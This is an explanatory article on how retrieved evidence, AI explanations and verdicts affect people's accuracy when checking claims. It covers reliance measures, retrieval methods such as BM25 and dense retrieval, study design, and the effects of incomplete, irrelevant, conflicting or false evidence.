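# Retrieved evidence and AI explanations as aids for people checking facts

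## What it means to check a claim with an aid, and how success is measured

Fact-checking means deciding whether a statement is true by comparing it with evidence. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have produced many more statements that need checking, and they can also help with checking. An aid is anything shown to people to help them judge a claim, such as excerpts from documents, an AI-written argument, or just the AI's answer. Researchers study whether people judge claims more accurately or more quickly with an aid, and how their judgement is affected when the AI is wrong.

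### The checking task

A participant in an experiment reads a claim, such as the invented "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and is the oldest steel bridge in the county", looks at an aid if there is one, and answers true or false. The experimenter already knows the correct label. In this example it is "false", because the bridge did open in 1931 but a steel footbridge upstream dates from 1927. A participant's accuracy is the share of claims on which their answer matches the label. Many experimenters also record the time spent on each claim.

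Studies take their accuracy labels from different sources. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used 200 claims from a collection whose writers had worked from Wikipedia and tried to fool other people. Half the claims were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view became the label. Accuracy in that experiment therefore means agreement with the majority of raters, so a participant who was right where the majority was wrong would be marked wrong.

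Raw accuracies from different studies are not comparable, because claims written to deceive and sentences from ordinary chatbot answers differ in how hard they are to check and in what makes them hard. It is more useful to compare accuracy with the unassisted baseline, which is the accuracy of comparable people who get no aid. The conditions for this baseline also vary between studies. Unassisted participants in the study by Si and colleagues saw only the claim and mostly made educated guesses, while those in the study by Jain and colleagues could research the sentence online.

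### Kinds of aid, from least to most directive

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker whose output comes in separable parts, which let them show some and hide others. The parts can conveniently be arranged in order.

Search results are at the bottom. They consist of the queries, the pages found, and a snippet from each page. For the bridge claim, the participant would get a list of local history pages and would still have to choose among them, read them and draw a conclusion. Selected quotations come next. These are a few excerpts that the AI copies word for word, such as a newspaper's line about the opening in May 1931. Both count as passages, meaning excerpts from existing documents that a search system selects and the participant sees unaltered. The selection already influences the reader a little. If the quotations leave out the 1927 footbridge, the claim will look true even though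 every quotation is genuine.

An explanation is text that an AI writes to justify a judgement about the claim. It might split the claim into the date and the "oldest" part, confirm the date, and say little about the rest. The verdict is the AI's own answer, here "true". AI confidence is the probability the AI assigns to its verdict, say 85%, which the participant can use to decide how much to rely on that answer.

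In practice the rungs overlap. The ChatGPT explanations that Si and colleagues showed also contained the verdict, and a low confidence figure can make a verdict less directive. Some aids are not on the ladder. A contrastive explanation pairs an AI-written argument that the claim is true with one that it is false. In a debate, two AI instances or people argue for opposite answers before a judge. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In routing by confidence, the organiser divides the work by accepting the AI's verdict where its confidence is high and sending the other claims to people.

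### Why human accuracy matters for AI

Developers train language models partly on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. If raters judge fluent but false answers to be accurate, training pushes the model to produce more of them. Jain and colleagues warn of this happening once AI output exceeds people's ability to evaluate it. Developers also use human ratings to test models. When an AI does the rating, they still use human judgements to train and evaluate that AI.

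Outside the laboratory, nobody checks a claim unless the user does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. An automatic fact-checker does not remove the problem, because somebody must still decide whether to believe it. Si and colleagues therefore judge success by the accuracy of the person using the AI, not the accuracy of the AI alone.

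### One accuracy figure, two very different aids

Let q be the share of claims on which the AI is right, R the person's accuracy on those claims, and W the person's accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy A is the weighted average of the two:

A = q·R + (1 − q)·W

The invented numbers below compare people without an aid and people with Aid X or Aid Y, for three AI systems of different quality.

| | R | W | A if q = 60% | A if q = 80% | A if q = 90% |
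|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 75% | 60% | 69% | 72% | 73.5% |
| Aid X | 95% | 30% | 69% | 82% | 88.5% |
| Aid Y | 85% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 83.5% |

With an AI that is right on 80% of claims, people score 82% with either aid, so an experimenter who reported only A would see no reason to prefer one. But people with Aid X catch only 30% of the AI's errors, half of what they would have got right unaided, while people with Aid Y catch 70%. With a weaker AI (q = 60%), people with Aid X do no better than people with no aid. With a stronger AI, they do better than people with Aid Y.

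The table holds R and W fixed while the AI changes, which probably makes Aid X look better than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable AI's errors are harder to detect because its output is more convincing. If so, W would fall as q rises.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, so that the person does worse than without it. Aid X causes over-reliance, lowering W from 60% to 30%. Under-reliance means not following the AI when it is right. Its rate is 1 − R, which is 5% for Aid X and 15% for Aid Y. Both terms describe behaviour, not trust, since a person may doubt an AI and still follow it to save time.

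Researchers measure over-reliance in different ways, which produce different figures. The simplest measure is how often people's final answers matched the AI's when it was wrong, which for true-or-false claims is 1 − W. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) uses a measure of this kind. But some people would have made the same mistake without the AI. In the table, people who saw no aid were wrong on 40% of the claims that the AI got wrong, and they cannot have been relying on it. Jain and colleagues instead ask whether people with the aid do worse on those claims than people without it. By that standard, Aid Y causes no over-reliance, while the simplest measure gives 30%.

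Their method also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. It sorts claims by the AI's final verdict, but the passages behind a wrong verdict may be sound. A person who reads those passages and reaches the right answer has made good use of the AI's work, even though the AI's verdict was wrong.

A third approach has the person answer first, then see the AI's advice and decide whether to revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter, all from cases where only the person or only the AI was right at the start. A person who was right can hold firm against bad advice or give in to it, and a person who was wrong can accept good advice or refuse it. When the first answer already matches the AI's, the final answer reveals little about reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this answer-first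 procedure. The procedure gives more detailed data, but it may also alter what it measures, because committing to an answer before seeing advice is a known way to reduce over-reliance, and people who read a chatbot's answer straight away make no such commitment.

How often people follow an AI's advice is a poor measure of how well they do. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) describe an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person's accuracy is 100% if they reject only the AI's wrong answers, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates the performance lost by relying on the AI too much or too little overall from the performance lost by failing to tell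 good advice from bad.

An AI's stated confidence might help people tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones, provided that confidence is calibrated. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the verdicts are right, so about 80% of verdicts given with 80% confidence should be right. An overconfident AI is right less often than its stated confidence implies. But calibration is not enough, because an AI that is right on 70% of claims could attach "70%" to every verdict. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence wouldn't help people decide which verdicts to doubt.

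### When people and AI together beat both

Complementarity means that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is a stricter test than whether people are more accurate with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish the two tests in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of 106 experiments. On average, the combinations performed better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two, people or AI, performed best alone.

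The formula shows what the stricter test demands. A exceeds the AI's own accuracy q only when

(1 − q)·W > q·(1 − R)

The left side is the share of claims on which the person corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share on which the person spoils a right answer by changing it to a wrong one. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 claims. People with Aid X correct 6 of its 20 errors and spoil 4 of its 80 right answers, for a net gain of 2. People with Aid Y correct 14 and spoil 12, also a net gain of 2. If the AI were right on 90 claims instead, there would be fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. At the same rates, people with Aid X would correct 3 and spoil 4.5, and people with Aid Y would correct 7 and spoil 13.5, so using the AI alone would be more accurate in both cases.

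Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version. They assume that when the person and the AI give the same answer, it becomes the final answer. Complementarity then holds exactly when two conditions are met. The person must be right more often than not when the two disagree and the final answer is the person's, and the AI must be right more often than not when they disagree and the final answer is the AI's. If the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, the first condition is enough.

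### Comparing groups of people

Experimenters measure an aid's effect by comparing people who have it with people who do not. In a between-subjects design, each person works under only one condition. Si and colleagues assigned 16 people to each of five conditions. Jain and colleagues, when they compared forms of assistance, had ten conditions with about 72 people in each. This design prevents people's experience with one aid from affecting how they use another, but the groups may differ in skill by chance.

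In a within-subjects design, the same people work under several conditions. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs*, for example, compares participants' answers with and without time pressure. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences in skill largely cancel out and the study needs fewer people. But participants learn or tire as they go, so the experimenter has to vary the order of conditions. They also cannot judge the same claim afresh a second time, so each condition needs different claims.

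Either way, the participants are usually lay people new to the task, as they were in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the papers in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They found that the typical study was a single session, with a median of 30 trials, and that it gave participants no practice and never told them which answers had been right.

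A study of a few dozen people can easily miss a real difference. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the accuracies of individuals who had no aid, or only passages, had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The average of 16 such people has a standard error of 12/√16 = 3 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4.2 points. An observed gap must be roughly twice that, nearly 9 points, to be statistically significant by the usual test. If one aid really were 5 points better than another, a study of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five. It would also exaggerate the difference whenever it detected one, because only gaps of about 9 points or more would be significant. Detecting the difference four times in five would take some 90 people per group.

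W is even harder to estimate. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right answer on 78% of the claims in that experiment, so the AI was wrong on only four or five of the 20 claims each person judged. Individual accuracies on those claims had a standard deviation of around 24 points in most groups, about what coin-tossing would produce. With 16 people per group, a true difference of 10 points in W is as easy to miss as a difference of 5 points in overall accuracy, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two aids are equally safe.

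Experimenters can estimate W better by including extra cases where the AI is wrong. Jakubik and colleagues asked participants to judge loan applications with help from a model that was right 85% of the time, but the model was wrong in 4 of the 12 cases each person saw. The overall accuracy measured in such a study is therefore people's accuracy with a less accurate AI than the real one. To estimate their accuracy with the real AI, one has to put R and W into the formula with the real q and assume that the chosen errors are typical of its errors.

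## Retrieved passages: how they are found and how much they help

People who get only passages have to work out for themselves whether the claim is true. Their accuracy depends on whether the search system finds the text that settles the claim and whether they notice and understand it.

### From documents to a few passages

A search system first splits its documents into passages. Short passages are quick to read, but a sentence that begins "The spacecraft" is of little use if the spacecraft's name is in the previous passage. The system then scores each passage by how well it matches the claim and shows the reader the few that score highest. For example, in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) split a copy of Wikipedia into 20.8 million passages of two sentences each and kept at most eight per claim.

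The older way of scoring relies on the words that the passage and the claim share. BM25, a standard formula of this kind, gives rare words more weight than common ones. It also corrects for length, because long passages contain more words of every sort. A passage's score is the sum, over the words in the claim, of

IDF × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/M))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and M is the average length in the collection. The constants k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words:

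IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

One claim in the experiment by Si and colleagues is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages averaging 100 words, 9 of which contain "Neptune" and 99 of which contain "spacecraft". IDF is then 4.66 for "Neptune" and 2.31 for "spacecraft". The table scores three invented passages on these two words alone.

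| Passage | Length | "Neptune" | "spacecraft" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 2 times | 1 time | 4.66 × 1.375 + 2.31 × 1 = 8.7 |
| B | 200 words | 0 times | 5 times | 2.31 × 1.55 = 3.6 |
| C | 100 words | 0 times | 0 times | 0 |

Passage A ranks first although B has more matching words. Repeating a word adds little because its contribution can't exceed 2.2 times its IDF. Passage C might begin "Voyager 2 flew past the eighth planet in 1989". That is useful evidence, but it scores zero because it shares neither word with the claim.

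Dense retrieval can find passages like C. It uses an encoder, a neural network that has learned to turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, or vectors. The encoder that Pavlíček and colleagues used produces 768 numbers for each text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the claim's vector u and the passage's vector v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If each text were represented by two numbers instead of 768, the claim might be (0.8, 0.6), passage C (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about car tyres (0.8, −0.6). C would score 0.96 and the tyre passage 0.28. But a passage can be close to the claim in meaning without helping to check it. For example, a passage about Voyager 2's visit to Uranus could score almost as high as C.

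Hybrid retrieval combines the two rankings. In a common method, a passage gets a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each list, and the system adds the two scores. A passage in 20th place on both lists gets 2/80 = 0.025, so it ranks above one that is first on one list and missing from the other (1/61 = 0.016). A slower model, called a reranker, can then read the claim together with each of the top candidates and reorder them.

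### Full and partial recall

Some claims need several pieces of evidence. In an invented example from Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim is that the founder of Acme was born in France. To confirm it, a reader needs three passages: one stating that Mira founded Acme, one that Mira was born in Alder, and one that Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim's words could easily miss it.

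Full recall is the share of claims for which the retrieved passages contain all the evidence needed. Partial recall is the share for which they contain at least some of it. If a search finds only two of the three Acme passages, the claim counts towards partial recall but not full recall. Researchers usually measure both against sentences that annotators marked as evidence, so both measures can be too low if the search found other sentences that would have done as well.

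Pavlíček and colleagues measured full recall on 128 claims that Wikipedia can settle. The selected passages contained all the evidence for 86 of the claims with BM25, 111 with dense retrieval and 109 with hybrid retrieval. Better recall did not clearly lead to better verdicts. A small AI model judged these claims and 65 others that lacked enough evidence either way. It was right on 61% of all the claims with BM25, 64% with dense retrieval and 60% with hybrid retrieval.

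### The experiment by Si and colleagues

Si and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. They took their 200 claims from a collection called FoolMeTwice, and checking each claim requires at least two different Wikipedia sentences.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The five groups of 16 saw:

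- the claim alone;
- the claim with ten passages from Wikipedia;
- the claim with an explanation by ChatGPT;
- the claim with a contrastive explanation by ChatGPT;
- the claim with both the passages and an explanation.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than 2026 models, and wrote its explanations from the same ten passages. Each participant judged 20 claims, ten true and ten false, in random order and without a time limit. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave their reasons in their own words. Si and colleagues report 1,500 judgements in total, but five groups of 16 people judging 20 claims each would give 1,600.

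A dense retriever using the GTR-XXL encoder found the passages. Full recall was 81.5% and partial recall 93.0%, meaning the passages contained all the evidence for 163 of the 200 claims, some of it for 23 and none for 14. Participants given the passages did worse where the evidence was incomplete.

The Neptune claim is true. Voyager 2, which flew past in August 1989, is the only spacecraft to have visited the planet, and Neptune had 14 known moons at the time of the study. The top passage described a spacecraft coming within 4,400 km of the planet's atmosphere and passing the moons Nereid and Triton. Readers could learn from this that a visit took place, but to judge the claim they also needed a count of the moons and evidence that no other spacecraft had made the trip.

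People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for people who also saw retrieved passages. This 14-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but with 16 people per group, the true gain could be from about 5 to 23 points. People with passages took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim, while those with ChatGPT's explanations were much faster and about as accurate overall.

Missing evidence explains only a minority of the errors people made with passages. Someone who always judged correctly from complete evidence, and tossed a coin otherwise, would have scored about 91%. Hasty reading probably explains some of the rest. The ten passages averaged 188 words each, or nearly 1,900 words per claim. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for silent reading, reading them all would take almost eight minutes. Most participants must have skimmed or stopped early, perhaps helped by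 the keywords the interface highlighted.

### Earlier experiments with retrieved evidence

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested retrieved evidence in Quizbowl, a quiz in which each question appears word by word and players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Players had an AI teammate that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions by word matching. The interface showed them any combination of the teammate's guesses, snippets of the texts it had found, and highlighted keywords, or none of these. The analysis covered 30 quiz enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices recruited online, who answered 600.

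Snippets raised novices' accuracy more than the other aids did, while highlighting helped experts most. On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts with snippets answered correctly before half of the question had appeared. No expert without snippets answered correctly until 72% of it had appeared.

But novices with these aids interrupted about as early as experts did, and were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that the novices trusted the AI too much. The snippets in this experiment came from the texts behind the AI's top guess, so they tended to support it. Experts sometimes made the opposite mistake. Three rejected the correct guess "Copernicus" although the snippet supported it, possibly because an unrelated "not" in the sentence confused them.

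Si and colleagues compared giving people passages with giving them no aid, but most people who want to check something can search for it. Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) used search as a tougher baseline in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*. Crowdworkers judged 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. All had a search bar that excluded fact-checking sites, and some first read a short brief about the claim.

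A brief consisting of one Wikipedia passage made participants no more accurate than the search bar alone. For the claim that Social Security was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the passage was about Francis Townsend's 1933 pension plan. It was on the right topic but did not settle the claim.

Briefs that broke the claim into questions and answered each one worked better. In the Social Security example, the question "Who invented social security?" led to an answer naming the Wisconsin political scientists who had developed the 1934 proposal. These briefs raised crowdworkers' accuracy by 10% and cut the time per claim from 8.8 minutes to about 7. Graduate students who volunteered gained only 4% in accuracy but were about 20% faster.

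The benefit probably comes partly from retrieval, since a question about a single fact is easier to search for than a whole claim. But a language model wrote the questions and answers in the automatic briefs, so these were not strictly passages. The most helpful briefs were written by people, but about 45% of the crowdworkers who had one never used the search bar, and people who didn't use it were less accurate.

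### How people search for themselves

Later studies suggest that how much a search bar helps depends on how people use it. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), people searched online to check news articles. They made 1.82 queries on average in sessions where they correctly identified a false article, and 1.53 in sessions where they took a false article to be true. In the sessions with correct judgments, their search results also came from sources rated slightly more reliable. These are correlations, and careful people may both search more and judge better.

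Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave each of 261 people one of three yes-or-no questions about medical treatments. Of those who saw ordinary search results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those whose results page also included an AI summary that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong.

Over a third of all participants opened no result, and some said that the snippets on the results page had been enough. About 40% of those snippets gave only a positive answer and 19% only a negative one, and people almost never clicked on the negative ones. Across all the versions of the page, including those with the wrong summary, 89% of people were right about melatonin for jet lag, where the answer is yes, but only 42% and 33% were right on the two questions where the answer is no. An average over several questions can therefore depend as much on which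 answers are correct as on how well people search.

### Ordering and highlighting the evidence

If people skim, the position of the decisive sentence matters. BM25 and dense retrieval both score each passage separately, so several of the top results may repeat the same fact while another necessary fact is far down the list. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose sentences one at a time, taking into account those it had already picked. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this method put a smallest set of sentences sufficient to check the claim at the top of the list for 63% of claims, compared with 32% for ranking by vector similarity. In a comparison on half of the claims, the success rate was 79% with the newer model o3 and 73% with GPT-4o.

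Five computer science students then checked 100 claims. The ranked list let them read one sentence after another and stop when they had enough evidence, while the alternative was a fixed selection made by a language model.

| | Ranked list | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 94% | 74% |
| Judged wrongly | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |

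Nearly all of the difference is in the claims that students could not decide. The fixed selection often left out something they needed, and they could not ask for more, so the study is as much evidence for letting people read on as for a better order. Five students are also too few to show how other people would do.

Highlighting is another way to direct attention. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that highlights the text or part of an image on a web page on which an AI based its answer. The study's 92 participants judged AI answers, some wrong, with and without the highlights. With the highlights, accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, and the average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds.

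However, the choice of what to highlight matters. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to decide whether sentences from AI answers were fit to cite as they stood. Some sentences were not, because the sources contained both supporting and contradicting evidence. People correctly rejected these sentences 27.9% of the time when they had the full sources without highlights, and 23.4% of the time when the supporting evidence was highlighted, a difference that could be due to chance. When the contradicting evidence was highlighted as well, the figure rose to 51.9%.

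Even that is hardly better than chance, and the conditions were favourable. Human annotators had chosen the highlights, so none marked the wrong sentence, whereas an automatic system's sometimes would.

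## When the retrieved evidence is irrelevant, incomplete or misleading

Retrieved passages may be irrelevant, leave out a fact the reader needs, contradict each other, or be relevant but false. The table illustrates each problem using the earlier claim about the Harrow Bridge, which did open in 1931 but is not the county's oldest steel bridge.

| Defect | Example | What a careful reader could notice | What they could not tell |
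|---|---|---|---|
| Off the subject | A history of a bridge in another county | It is about a different bridge | Whether better evidence exists |
| Missing a needed fact | A news report of the opening in May 1931 | Nothing compares the bridge with others | That there is an older footbridge |
| Conflicting | A leaflet with the words "the county's oldest steel bridge", and a record of the 1927 footbridge | They cannot both be right | Which is right, unless the sources or details give it away |
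| Relevant but false | The leaflet alone | Perhaps nothing | That the leaflet is wrong |

There is little direct evidence on how people cope with these defects. Researchers have deliberately withheld a needed fact or added a useless passage, but only with small groups, and tests with conflicting passages had even fewer participants. Almost no experiments seem to have deliberately given people false passages. The best evidence on false passages comes from studies in which people ran their own searches and the experimenters did not choose the results.

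### Passages that leave out a needed fact

Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, used questions that require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. One asked which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The AI, a small language model of a type called BERT that predates ChatGPT, answered "Alicia Vikander". The paragraph about the film partly supports this answer, but a reader needs another paragraph to learn that Vikander is Swedish. Each participant saw ten questions, three of which the AI had answered incorrectly, and said whether they agreed with the AI. The analysis covered 95 people in four groups.

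People who saw only the first paragraph agreed with 61% of the AI's wrong answers. Those who also saw the paragraph with the missing fact agreed with 47%. Agreement with right answers hardly differed (89% and 88%), so seeing the missing fact helped mainly when the AI was wrong.

Some people noticed that the evidence was incomplete and trusted the AI anyway. One participant commented that some questions were about two games while the article covered only one, but still felt certain because the AI was right most of the time. Even people with complete evidence accepted almost half of the wrong answers, and highlighting the decisive sentences made no difference.

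These participants saw the AI's answer along with the passages, so the figures partly reflect trust in the AI. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one group saw only passages, and the results can be split by whether the search had found all the evidence. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right answer on 131 of the 163 claims with complete evidence (80.4%) and 25 of the 37 with incomplete evidence (67.6%). The second set is so small that the difference could be chance, though it is in the expected direction. Without any passages, ChatGPT was right on 59.5% of the 200 claims.

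People in all four groups that had an aid were also less accurate on the claims with incomplete evidence. The drop was especially large for people who had passages, with or without an explanation. Si and colleagues do not report the same pattern for people who saw only the claim, which suggests that these claims were not simply harder. But each group made only about 60 judgements on these claims, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Accuracy may have dropped less for people who had only an explanation because ChatGPT could fill some gaps from what it had learned in training.

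### What to conclude from finding nothing

A reader who finds no support for a claim still has to decide whether the claim is false. One participant in the group given both passages and an explanation had to judge the false claim "The Bee Gees went on tour eleven times." ChatGPT's explanation listed nine tours and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. The participant judged the claim true, despite noting that the passages were mostly about songs and adding, "I didn't find anything about 11 tours, just a couple of them."

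Their comment does not explain that last step. They may have thought the passages did not settle the question, and guessed. The experiment offered only "true" and "false", so they could not answer that the evidence was insufficient. The nine tours do not strictly disprove the claim, because a list compiled from ten passages may be incomplete.

Still, finding no support is usually some evidence against a claim, and how much depends on how good the search is. Suppose that 100 of 200 claims are true, and that a search finds apparent support for 80 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. Of the 110 claims left without support, 20 are true, so each has an 18% chance of being true. If a poorer search finds support for only 30 of the true claims and still 10 of the false ones, the chance is 44% (70/160), and the reader learns very little from finding nothing. People who don't know how often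 the search misses evidence can't judge how much a lack of support counts against a claim.

People in this group made other errors like the Bee Gees one. Si and colleagues examined the reasons these participants gave for being wrong when the explanation was right. In 38.1% of cases, participants had misread the evidence, and in 28.6% they had to guess because there was too little of it.

### Passages that do not help

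A search that misses the needed fact usually still returns something on the topic. Goyal and colleagues imitated this with another of their groups. For about half of the questions, the second paragraph was a search result that did not help answer the question.

| | Useful second paragraph | Useless second paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 93% | 74% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 53% | 60% |
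| Judged correctly overall | 78% | 65% |

The difference for wrong answers could easily be chance, but the difference for right answers is too large for that. People who saw no second paragraph lacked the same fact as those who saw the useless one, yet they accepted 89% of the right answers. The useless paragraph thus seems to have made people doubt right answers without helping them catch wrong ones. Perhaps they expected it to confirm the answer and took it as a bad sign when it didn't. But the groups had only about 24 people each, so this is only suggestive.

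Passages on an unrelated subject should be the easiest to dismiss, if people look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot their own questions. Some answers had no links, some had links to relevant websites, and some had links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Relevant links raised trust by about 0.4 points compared with no links, and random ones raised it by about 0.1.

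Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links. When they checked a random link, they trusted the answer no more than they trusted answers without links, so they seem to have given irrelevant links no credit.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a much larger experiment, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Links raised trust just as much when one of them was broken, invalid or made up as when the answer had its original links. However, only one link per answer was bad, and for two of the nine topics Google's original answer already contained made-up references. Both experiments measured trust, not accuracy, so they do not show how many more false answers people would have accepted.

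### Passages that conflict

People have to read both sides to notice a conflict, and in the experiment by Chu and colleagues, most people without highlights missed it. Those who do notice a conflict need some way to resolve it. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) includes a test in which four language-technology researchers judged 20 claims with conflicting evidence. They often answered "unsure". Their accuracy improved when they also got background on the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, but adding AI-generated background on the sources tended to mislead them. With so few people and claims, these results are only suggestive.

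When two equally credible passages conflict, "unsure" is a reasonable answer, but most of the experiments described so far made people choose between true and false. When a reader chooses wrongly, the experimenter cannot determine whether they recognised the conflict and guessed or believed the wrong passage.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) gave non-experts claims to judge, along with an AI's verdict and evidence they could open. Warren had removed the sources' names, but participants' comments suggest that they still tried to work out how reliable each source was. Without a name or date, they could judge only by style and content, both of which can seem reliable in a false passage.

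### False evidence in people's own searches

Media literacy guides often advise people to search online when they doubt a news story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023; *Nature*, 2024 volume) tested this advice in five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They took the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers, usually five per article, rated the same articles, and their most common rating became the article's label.

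In two of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to search online or not. In the other three, people rated an article, were told to search, and then rated it again. The last two columns show the percentage-point increase in how often people rated articles as true.

| Experiment | Comparison | Articles | Rise for false articles | Rise for true articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | Up to 48 hours old | 5.7 | 7.2 |
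| 2 | Before and after | Up to 48 hours old | 7.1 | 2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3 | Before and after | Three to six months old | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after | On COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | 6.7 | 3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5 | Separate groups | Up to 72 hours old | 10.7 | 15.0 |

In the first experiment, the share of ratings in which people believed a false article rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to "false". In the before-and-after experiments, people might have changed some answers on a second look even without searching. The two experiments with separate groups don't have this problem, and their results were in the same direction.

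Searching made people more inclined to believe both true and false articles, so whether it helps depends on how many of the articles they read are true. Based on the fifth experiment's results, people who search gain more correct beliefs than false ones if over 42% of the articles are true. Based on the second experiment's results, the share would have to be over 77%. Belief in true articles rose mainly for those from low-quality sites. Many people already believed the true stories from mainstream sites, which left less room for improvement.

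In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results that participants saw. The researchers classified the sites using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news outlets. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one.

The increase in false belief was concentrated among people with poor search results. When at least a tenth of the links led to unreliable sites, people believed false articles more often than those who had not searched. People who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as often as those who had not searched.

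The wording of the search affected the results. About 9% of searches used the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this difference came from searches returning the original article, but with that article removed the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

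When a claim contains an unusual phrase, any search that favours rare shared words, as BM25 does, may fill its top results with pages from the unreliable sites that use the phrase. Researchers call a topic on which a search finds little credible information a data void. Someone searching for such a topic may find several sites that repeat the story and take them for independent confirmation, although low-quality sites often copy from each other. The passages can all be on the subject and agree with each other, so the reader can't see the problem from the text alone. Checking where the sites got the story, or searching in different words, might reveal it.

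Aslett and colleagues point out that the split by quality of results does not prove that bad results caused the false beliefs. People's own search terms partly determined what they saw, and people with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline. Those people might have believed more false articles whatever the search returned. The labels are also uncertain, because the fact-checkers agreed only moderately with each other. The experiments ran between late 2019 and late 2021, before search engines put AI-written answers above the results.

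### When searching helps

Other experiments found that searching helped people recognise false information. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They seem to have doubted the videos from the start, which may have made contrary evidence easier to accept.

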